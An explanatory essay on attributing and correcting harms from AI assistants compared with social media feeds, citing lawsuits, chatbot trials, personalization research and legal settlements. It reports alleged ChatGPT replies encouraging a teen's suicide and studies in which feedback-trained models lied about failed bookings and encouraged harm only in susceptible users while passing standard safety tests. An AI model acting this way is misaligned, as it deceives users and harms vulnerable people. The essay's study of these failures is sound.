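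The user also shapes the conversation. Someone who rejects every cautious answer until the assistant gives a less cautious one has helped produce that answer, although a company can reasonably be expected to foresee this. Transcripts also reveal little about the rest of a user's life. Li and colleagues point out that if a person grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be using it because they are isolated, or both.

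### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, about seven months after he began using ChatGPT regularly. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court. Their law firm, Edelson PC, set out their claims in the *First Amended Complaint*. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

According to the complaint, Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and within months treated it as his closest confidant. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of himself that Adam showed him, but that it had seen everything. It later discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from leaving a sign his family might find, and offered to help him write a farewell letter. His parents' lawyers say that OpenAI's role would have stayed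 hidden if the family had not searched his devices after his death.

The complaint also blames specific decisions at OpenAI. It alleges that in May 2024 the company replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to keep them going, and that on February 12, 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

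This before-and-after comparison is the closest the complaint comes to a causal test. It is weak on its own, because a boy in growing distress might have written more whatever the rules were. But a change to the rules would presumably have affected many other users at about the same time. If the change drew distressed people into longer conversations, OpenAI's logs should show a similar jump that February among others who talked about self-harm. OpenAI could check this, but the family would need access to the logs.

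The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that nothing stopped the conversations. The same software rated the self-harm risk of the last image Adam sent at zero. If these figures are right, OpenAI had many chances to intervene. That supports a claim of negligence, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT's answers caused his death.

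OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is to blame for Adam's death. In a November 2025 filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that went back several years before he first used it. TechSpot quotes OpenAI as also arguing that his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI's terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. The company also says that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively, and that OpenAI has given the court the full transcripts under seal.

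The terms-of-service argument is mainly about who should bear responsibility, since breaking a rule doesn't change what effect the answers had. The argument about earlier suicidal thoughts is about causation, and the complaint supports part of it by quoting Adam's statement that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The two sides disagree about whether he would have died that April without ChatGPT. His parents could point out that he had lived with such thoughts for about five years, and OpenAI could answer that the risk of suicide rises during the teenage years anyway. His history made his death more likely, but it may also have made him more susceptible to what ChatGPT wrote.

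Counting messages does little to show whether the harm can be traced to ChatGPT. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but an answer urging him to call a crisis line presumably counts as a mention too. OpenAI's count of 100 referrals is no better, because a conversation can contain both good advice and encouragement to ignore it. A court would need to read the exchanges in order, and the sealed transcripts should make that possible, at least for the judge and the two sides.

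The case is still at an early stage. The court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), and the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. In August, the judge was still approving the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (December 1, 2026) describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

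### Prior illness and coincidence

A skeptic can accept that every transcript is genuine and still doubt that the assistant caused the harm. People who are already in distress look for someone to talk to, and late at night they may turn to a chatbot. Some users would also die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year among the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025. Some of those people would have talked to it about their plans, and their families would find the conversations.

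By the same arithmetic, national statistics cannot rule out harm from the product. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1 percent, about 720 more people would die each year. Those deaths would be spread over many countries and would be far too few to stand out from ordinary variation. ChatGPT might also prevent some deaths by persuading people to get help, and that effect would be just as hard to detect.

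Lawsuits filed in 2026 differ in how much of the alleged harm prior illness could explain. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He was already having intense delusions when he shared them with ChatGPT, so he has to show that they would have been milder or shorter without it.

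The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, makes almost the opposite case. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups representing them, says Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. It alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias had written on the back of a painting that the flourishing mind suffers in the presence of man.

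Such unusual vocabulary is a useful clue because it may connect what a user read with what he later thought. The evidence would be stronger if the transcript showed that ChatGPT introduced the idea, since a boy interested in Greek philosophy could have raised it himself. The absence of a known illness rules out only one rival explanation, because teenagers can hide distress from their families. Philosophical talk about suffering is also less obviously harmful than the answers quoted in *Raine*, so the first step of attribution may be harder here even if the second is easier.

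A user's prior illness complicates tracing harm to the product least when the alleged harm did not depend on the user's state of mind. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her seizure medicine. The advice could have killed her partly because she had epilepsy. If the transcript contains the schedule and she followed it, doctors can use what they know about the drug to assess whether the schedule caused her death.

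A disturbing transcript doesn't prove that an assistant caused harm, because prior illness or self-selection could also explain it. But both complicated cases about feeds as well, and those cases were harder still because the content came from many authors. Acute harms should still be easier to trace to an assistant than to a feed, though many individual cases will stay uncertain.

### What trials of chatbots have found

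Lawsuits can't show what assistants do to people in general, so researchers have begun to run trials. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks. The nine versions of the task combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

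The updated report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This could mean that heavy use harms people, or that people who are already struggling use chatbots more. The random assignment can't separate these explanations because it determined which kind of chatbot people used, not how much they used it.

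The null result also supports only a limited conclusion. With about 327 people for each way of communicating, a simple comparison was likely to detect a difference only if it was about 0.2 standard deviations or larger, which is over three times the size of the Facebook effect. The trial gives little support to the idea that an engaging voice does large damage within a month. Because it had no group without a chatbot, it can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

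UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a small trial that did compare a chatbot with other activities. Over two weeks, 296 first-semester students texted a randomly chosen peer, chatted with a supportive AI friend or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a peer became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal. A chatbot can thus leave someone worse off than they might have been by taking up time they would have spent with people, even if nothing in the transcript looks wrong.

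A much larger experiment suggests direct harm. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the research network CESifo followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that talking to a chatbot may have made people lonelier. A trial of that size can detect effects that Fang's would have missed, so the two results need not conflict.

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

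The best evidence about a single feature comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They recruited 1,400 American adults and analyzed data from 1,364. One group discussed personal problems with a sycophantic assistant, a second with a neutral one, and a third with one that challenged them. A fourth group had no assistant. All three assistants ran on the same version of GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone, so they differed mainly in how they responded to the user's views. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

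On a seven-point scale comparing the assistant's advice with that of friends and family, people with the sycophantic assistant were 0.37 points closer to preferring the assistant's advice than people with the neutral one. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70, but spent no less time with other people. The other three main outcomes (feeling understood by people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself) did not change significantly.

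These results deserve moderate confidence. The researchers registered the satisfaction measure in advance, but as an exploratory outcome, and both effects are small. The neutral assistant was also less affirming than a typical commercial product, because a second pass removed validating language from its answers. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of affirmation, but doesn't measure the effect of starting to use ChatGPT.

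In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other party in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had one with the neutral assistant. Cheng's team had found that people the model flattered were less willing to make amends than people it criticized. The two studies measured different outcomes, but the new result makes it more likely that the criticism caused part of the difference Cheng's team found.

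Even a solid average effect is weak evidence about any one user. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate the difference in social satisfaction at 0.20 standard deviations. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random person with the sycophantic assistant will be less satisfied than a random person from the other group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Neither a judge nor a user who has come to find their friends disappointing can tell from this whether the assistant is to blame.

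### Acute and diffuse harm

Diffuse harm, a small effect spread over many people or years, may be at least as hard to attribute to assistants as to feeds. Suppose accountants who rely on an assistant gradually lose the ability to spot a suspicious figure. Their work may well be better than before while they have the assistant. The loss appears only when the assistant fails or is unavailable, and by then they have also grown older, changed jobs and worked with new software. Comparing them with accountants who avoided assistants would not establish whether the assistant caused the loss, because people who avoid a tool that nearly everyone in their profession uses are unusual in other ways.

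A narrowing of users' opinions could be hard to trace to AI assistants. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant moved people toward more extreme political views. Researchers can measure this kind of change by giving other people a different assistant and comparing the two groups. But if the few models that most people use all favored the same way of thinking about a subject, their users' views could all shift together, and comparing one user with another would not reveal the shift.

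Researchers studying AI assistants have one advantage over those who studied social media feeds by having people deactivate their accounts. Leaving Facebook removes news, friends, advertisements and arguments all at once, whereas Ibrahim's team could change how an assistant responded to people's views and leave most of the rest alone. That makes it easier to trace a diffuse effect to a particular feature over a few weeks. The advantage shrinks in trials lasting years, because assistants are updated frequently. At ChatGPT's usual pace, a three-year study would cover about fifteen major versions, and even a clear result would not show which of them caused the harm.

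Providers are in the best position to find out whether a flattering assistant weakens users' judgment, since they could randomly give some users a less flattering one and follow both groups for years. They face less outside pressure to run this experiment than to prevent suicides, because small losses of judgment don't lead to lawsuits. Correction that relies on identifiable victims will therefore probably address acute harms more than gradual ones.

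## Optimization fitted to each user

Ibrahim's team could trace an effect to flattery because everyone in a group talked to the same assistant. Outside a trial, two people who ask ChatGPT the same question on the same day may get different answers, because the product has different information about each of them. A fault may then appear in only one person's conversations, and a fix that works on a tester's account may not work on a user's.

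### Four kinds of personalization

"Personalization" covers four processes. A ranking system, such as the one behind a feed, chooses among existing items for each person. An assistant adapts within a conversation because the model's input includes everything written so far. With memory, the product stores information about a person and adds it to the input of later conversations. A company can also train the model on users' ratings or chats, which changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds.

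| Process | Who uses it in assistants | What one repair reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking existing items | OpenAI, for ads in ChatGPT | Everyone the formula serves |
| Adapting within a conversation | Every assistant | Everyone's new conversations |
| Memory | OpenAI and Google, among others | Everyone's model, but not what the product has already stored |
| Training shared weights on user feedback | OpenAI and, in a live test, Meta | Everyone who uses that model |

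AI assistants' memory of their users has grown quickly. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT in 2024 mostly saved what users told it to remember. In April 2025 the company added a background process that writes its own notes from past chats, and the 2026 version relies mainly on that process. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the assistant can also draw on a user's files and on connected apps such as Gmail. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini app similarly searches a user's email, photos, past chats and YouTube history for whatever seems relevant to a question, if the user has connected those services.

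Both companies also use some of this material for training. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information if the user leaves a setting on. Google trains on users' prompts, Gemini's answers, and the excerpts and inferences Gemini used to write those answers, but not directly on people's inboxes or photo libraries. In both cases, the training updates a model that many people share. A company could also give each user a small set of extra weights trained only on that person's ratings, but neither OpenAI nor Google describes doing so.

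### What a rollback leaves behind

Correction is easier when users share the same model weights, because replacing one model changes the answers they all get. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it rolled back GPT-4o.

Stored memories can outlast such a repair. Suppose a man spends March telling a flattering assistant that his sister is plotting against him, and the memory process records that she is hostile and that he has cut her off. In April the company restores a sound model. That model receives the note at the start of his next conversation, and nothing in particular marks it as unreliable. The company could delete every note written in March, but that would also delete many accurate ones.

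The man could delete the note, but he believes it. He might also have trouble finding it. OpenAI warns that the memory summary it shows users can leave out details, and that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Corrections don't always work either. Google's list of known problems includes Gemini recommending a steakhouse a week after a user says they don't usually eat steak.

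### What a blank account misses

Outside testers often use a fresh account with no history. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference a history makes. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw undeserved agreement, each fitted to one of 953 invented people. They sent the messages to 14 models with and without the matching person's profile, and counted a response as inappropriate agreement if the model failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. Placing the profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average.

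An earlier conversation with a different invented person also raised the rate, while a long impersonal analysis lowered it slightly. So personal material seems to matter, and input length alone doesn't explain the effect. The test covers single replies to invented users, so it can't show how large the effect is after a year of real use.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models generally agreed more with users when they had a memory profile, but Llama 4 Scout did not, perhaps because it was poor at building a profile. Information about the user did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1 either. Developers can apparently limit the problem, but a tester with a blank account can't find out whether a developer has done so.

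If an assistant's bad behavior depends on what it remembers about a user, testing blank accounts won't reveal it, no matter how many are tested. Reading real users' histories would help, but a small sample could still miss a harm concentrated among a few users. If an assistant behaves badly with 2 percent of its users, an inspector who reads the full records of 100 randomly chosen users has a 13 percent chance of picking none of the affected users (0.98^100).

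Memory also makes it harder to tell what led to a particular answer. ChatGPT sometimes lists the past chats, files or emails that it drew on, but OpenAI says the list may be incomplete. Shared links to a conversation omit the list, so a journalist who receives one can't see which memories helped produce the answer.

### A model that singled out susceptible users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what could happen if a company trained a model directly on its users' approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated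 the process.

The researchers set up four kinds of conversation. Simulated users talked about personal problems as they might with a therapist, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to try something harmful, or raised political questions. At first the researchers made all of these users reward bad answers, and harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the booking software failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

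A more realistic version of the therapy conversations split users into two groups. Most were independent people who gave sensible ratings. A minority were gullible or overdependent, and approved when the model encouraged behavior such as drug use. Even when this minority was only 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't state that these users were gullible.

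This selectivity follows from the training. The model earned the best ratings from both groups by encouraging only the 2 percent of users who would approve. Encouraging everyone would have led the other 98 percent to mark it down, and encouraging nobody would have lost the approval of the 2 percent. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because a model normally has no information about the individual rater.

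The remedies worked only in part:

- **Mixing in safety training.** Even when ordinary safety examples made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, harmful behavior fell little. The model did score better on standard safety tests, which could have reassured a company that relied on them.
- **Filtering the training data.** A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking task it stopped the lies about successful bookings, and the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.
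- **Testing the finished model.** Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. For the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users, its scores were no different from those of the original.

Using another model to review the conversations did reveal the cruder behavior in the therapy and political tasks. But this check requires conversations like those used in training, and only the provider has those.

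The experiment is limited evidence about today's products. The users were simulated, the models were small (the largest, which also turned harmful, had 27 billion weights), and the researchers chose the 2 percent figure rather than estimating how many people are susceptible. Still, it shows that selective harm can arise from an ordinary training goal without anyone intending it. The GPT-4o update drew complaints quickly, partly because it flattered people generally. A model that flattered only those who welcomed it would have drawn far fewer complaints.

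### Training on real reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model on the heart ("Love") reactions that people left on the Meta AI chatbot's answers. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them early on were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week.

Users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so the team trained a model to predict which answers would get one and used its predictions as a reward signal, alongside signals for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, a version with a small weight on hearts got 9.7 percent more of them than the baseline, and one with three times that weight got 28 percent more.

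The second version lost more helpfulness in offline scoring, and both lost some safety. Hearts conflicted with safety, partly because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one. When optimized too strongly for hearts, the model also began ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues noticed this and recommended balancing hearts against the other signals, so the company's own checks worked to that extent.

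Hearts also came disproportionately from certain uses, including personal writing and what the team calls "AI bonding". Training on hearts therefore fits a model that all users share to a minority of its conversations. Someone who uses the assistant to check a contract gets a bubblier tone because other people liked that tone in other kinds of conversation.

### When each model learns from its own audience

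User feedback could also make competing assistants diverge. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers.

To test how such audiences might change language models, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of each model, one on simulated feedback from an audience of 90 percent Democrats and the other on feedback from 90 percent Republicans. They used real survey data to decide what each group would prefer. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ sharply. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, chose different answers on 41 percent of the questions, compared with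 21 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12 percent for Mistral-7B. In all 15 runs, the average difference between the copies matched the politics of their feedback.

These percentages come from a stress test. Real audiences are less lopsided than 90 to 10, and with gentler training the copies of Qwen and Mistral disagreed on only 3 to 4 percent of questions. Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance, since the team didn't compare two copies trained on the same audience. The full spiral in the paper also requires users to notice such differences and switch assistants because of them, and no one has shown that they would.

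If it did happen, complaints would become less useful, because the people most likely to object to an assistant's slant would be using a different assistant, and those who remained would mostly approve of the slant. The most promising remedy is to pool feedback. When the researchers gradually replaced each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the general population, disagreement fell from 32 percent to 4 percent. However, they ran this test only once, on a very small model. Competing companies also have little reason to share their ratings.

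A single model trained on pooled feedback can also learn to give different users different answers. In one exploratory run, the team trained such a model on balanced feedback that named each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions, while Qwen almost never did. An inspector who left out the user's party would see only a separate, neutral set of answers.

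### An average that hides two percent

Suppose users rate an assistant 4.00 out of 5 on average. An update pleases 98 percent of them slightly more, raising their average rating to 4.05, and harms the other 2 percent. The harmed users might realize something is wrong and lower their rating to 2.00, or they might enjoy what is harming them, as Williams's simulated users did, and raise it to 4.50.

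| Group | Before | After, if the harmed users notice | After, if they enjoy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 98 percent | 4.00 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| The 2 percent | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| All users | 4.00 | 4.01 | 4.06 |

The average rises in both cases. In the first, it is 0.98 × 4.05 + 0.02 × 2.00 = 4.009. The average would fall only if the harmed users lowered their rating by more than 2.45 points, to below 1.55. A company that looked only at the average would release the update. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and 2 percent of them would be more than 24 million people.

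Breaking ratings down by group would expose the first case immediately, because one group's score has halved. In the second case, the breakdown would be misleading because the harmed group's ratings improve the most. The company would need a measure that doesn't depend on approval, such as how often a clinician would judge an answer harmful. If that rate rose from 1 percent to 30 percent among the affected users and stayed at 1 percent for everyone else, the overall rate would rise to only about 1.6 percent. The thirtyfold increase within the affected group would be much harder to overlook than the small overall rise.

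The company also has to know which group to examine. If the harmed users are spread evenly across ages and countries, a breakdown by age or country won't reveal them. To find them, the company may have to infer from people's chats who is lonely or manic, which many users would find intrusive. Li and colleagues also warn that subgroup analysis can produce unreliable findings unless researchers design it well. A company that checked 100 groups with the usual 5 percent threshold would see about five apparent changes by chance alone. It can reduce this problem by choosing a few groups in advance, for reasons such as those Williams's experiment suggests, and checking whether any alarming result recurs in new data.

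### Asking people what they want

Personalization could also make correction easier, because an assistant can ask what a person values instead of guessing from clicks. A user can tell ChatGPT in plain words what to bring up and when, and could ask it to point out the other side whenever they complain about their husband. An assistant could also ask a month later whether its advice had helped. Feeds got little direct feedback of this kind, since few people used the controls or answered surveys.

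Some evidence suggests that better questions produce better answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human judgments that developers can use to train models, to see whether people preferred the more agreeable of two responses. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 8.6 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which drew on people recruited in five countries for a study of differences in values, the gap was only 1.5 points.

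The contrast was sharper when a user had made an unjustified claim about morals or another person. Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable response by 23 points, while Community Alignment's participants slightly favored the less agreeable one. The two datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the way people were asked for their preferences may not explain the whole gap. Still, people don't seem to reward flattery under all conditions, which suggests that a company can do better than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

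If long use changes what people feel and notice, as Ifländer and colleagues suggest, their considered views may also be an unreliable guide, because the new preferences can feel like their own. A woman who has come to prefer her assistant's company to her friends' might say, on reflection, that she is happy with this. A company could partly address this by asking her at the start what she hopes for and comparing her later answers, or by asking about events, such as how often she saw her friends last month. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and an assistant that held her to last year's wishes would be annoying.

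Goals written in words can go wrong too. Bhattacharjee's team picked values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favor agreement. When they trained a small model against scoring instructions that stressed those values, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played them down. The effect is modest, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others, so the danger comes from particular wordings rather than from written goals in general.

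On balance, the optimists are right that assistants make better proxies available than feeds did. A company can easily learn what users want because they are already used to explaining it. But YouTube also had a better proxy than watch time and never disclosed how much weight it gave that proxy. Whether a provider uses what people tell it will depend partly on what it loses when they say they want to use the product less.

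### Advertising and subscriptions

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads for adults in the United States on its free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers and that the company does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Labeled ads would appear below the answer, but not near topics such as health, mental health or politics.

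OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue at $1 billion by the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that the rate rose from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion by early December, after the Cyber Monday sales. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI projects $100 billion a year by 2030.

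How advertisers pay affects what the company gains from a user's attention. OpenAI lets them pay for views or clicks, or aim for purchases. Payment for views rewards the company for long use, as it does with a social media feed, because more conversations create more places for ads. But by August most campaigns used pay-per-click or aimed for results such as sales. These reward the company for knowing what a person is about to buy, which makes the assistant's memory more valuable, and OpenAI's ad system may already draw on a user's wider ChatGPT history where settings allow. Keeping ads out of conversations about mental health removes the direct reward for prolonging them, but the company could still gain indirectly, because a person who grows attached to the assistant during such a conversation will probably bring it their shopping questions too.

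Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward the company when users spend more time and return more often, whereas the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic says it will keep Claude free of ads and earn its money from subscriptions and business contracts. It has a commercial interest in this contrast with OpenAI, and it leaves open the possibility of reconsidering.

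On a fixed-price plan without ads, someone who talks to the assistant for six hours a day pays the same as someone who uses it for ten minutes but costs much more to serve, so the provider has less reason to prolong conversations. It still has a reason to make the assistant likable, because people cancel products they don't enjoy, and Meta's data linked hearts to continued use. In October 2025, before it had any ads, OpenAI set its goal of raising daily users. Subscriptions therefore weaken the incentive to take up people's time more than the incentive to flatter them.

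Companies' choice of income source may not be stable either. Android Authority (2026) reported that Google was open to ads in the Gemini app three months after an executive said, in January 2026, that there were no plans for them. OpenAI lets free users turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. Outsiders can check whether an ad carries a label, but not whether the assistant's training rewards time spent. OpenAI's promise on that point is voluntary, as was the policy on political content that Meta later dropped.

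## How far the law has come for feeds and for assistants

OpenAI could withdraw its promise about time spent in ChatGPT at any time, because no law required the company to make it. A legal rule can remove that choice, and four tests measure how mature the law on a product is. First, the law must impose a duty that binds the company whether or not it agrees. Second, a regulator, court or private plaintiff must be able to enforce that duty. Third, they must be able to get the evidence, most of which the company holds. Fourth, the remedy must extend to the product's design, since a company can pay a fine and leave the product unchanged.

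A law can pass all four tests without changing the proxy. For example, a rule that locks teenagers out of an app at midnight changes the app's design, but not which posts it puts first when they can use it.

### Immunity and the way around it

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law passed in 1996, online services are not legally responsible for what their users post. For most of the history of feeds, courts often dismissed lawsuits over harmful posts before plaintiffs could demand internal documents, so plaintiffs lost access to evidence as well as their claims.

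Lawyers eventually got around it by suing over app features that the company itself had built. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes the first such case to reach a jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian known as K.G.M., started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters for her compulsive use. The companies pointed to abuse at home and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor. The jurors had to find that her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not that the apps had created them, and that the defective design had directly caused her distress. On March 25, 2026, the Los Angeles jury awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive, and assigned 70 percent of the payment to Meta. The trial judge refused to overturn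 the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta is appealing.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million under a different theory, that the company had misled consumers about how safe its platforms were for children. A judge then decided the second phase of the case, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, and in August ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and make changes that protect teenagers over the next five years (Sinkewicz, 2026, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*). The judge likened the platforms to factories, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The comparison suits nuisance law, which courts have long used to make polluters clean up. The order seems to be the first from an American court requiring a large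 platform to redesign its product because of harm to young users.

The European Union relied on legislation instead. Since August 2023, the Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, explain how they rank posts, and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The European Commission enforces these duties and can demand data and fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, so on paper the act easily passes the first three tests.

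The act has been slower to produce design changes beyond the optional feed. The Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta in April 2026 for failing to keep children under 13 off its services, and in July for addictive design, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising. The July findings covered infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, which adults also get. But preliminary findings are accusations that Meta can answer, and they don't require it to change anything before a final decision.

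### What Meta agreed to

State attorneys general sued Meta in October 2023, and four of them took the company to trial in Oakland in August 2026. Like K.G.M.'s lawyers, they avoided Section 230 by attacking Meta's design, business practices and public statements. California's lawyer told the jury that Meta made its money by drawing people in, keeping them on its apps and collecting their data, while concealing the damage this did (Fortune, 2026).

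On August 26, in the second week of the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories for up to $17.1 billion, before the jury reached a verdict. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, after a hearing in which she pressed the lawyers on its details (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*) and raised concerns about ways around the new parental controls (Daily Journal). Her approval made the terms a court judgment, which took effect the next day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement. Texas announced a separate one of more than $1 billion, which probably explains why Meta gives a total of about $18 billion.

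Under the judgment, teenagers lose access to Facebook and Instagram after two hours of combined use a day, and between midnight and 6 a.m. They can still send messages, and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count toward the two hours. Meta must interrupt them with pauses after 60 and 90 minutes, hide like counts by default and disable filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Teenagers need a supervising parent's approval to loosen the time limits.

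To apply these terms, Meta has to know which users are teenagers. Within a year it must check the age of every user in the settling states. If it uses commercially available methods, it may mistake no more than 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds, and 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds, for adults. If it hasn't checked a new user's age after two weeks, it must treat that user as a teenager. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the judgment doesn't limit how often Meta may mistake adults for minors (EFF, 2026). It also argues that the terms make Meta watch its users more closely, for instance by tracking devices and phone numbers to find a teenager's second account.

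The judgment gives the states good access to evidence. An independent auditor has access to Meta's raw data, internal documents and staff, and reports to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The public will get summaries, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, who expects the full reports to stay confidential. Parents would then be unable to check for themselves how safe the apps are.

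The payments are smaller relative to Meta's revenue than the headline suggests. The guaranteed installments come to about $1.17 billion a year for ten years. Meta took in $59.4 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, so each annual installment equals less than two days of advertising revenue at that rate.

### A deal that depends on rivals

About $5 billion of the total, and a stricter version of the limits, depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap. If all three become bound by equivalent rules, Meta must cut teenagers' time to an hour per app and extend the nightly block to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The rivals could become bound through their own settlements, through legislation, or by adopting the rules voluntarily and letting an auditor certify them. Meta owes the extra payments only if the largest of them also owes the states comparable sums. The two-hour limit and the midnight block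 last only five years unless the rivals join, in which case the time restrictions continue for the full ten.

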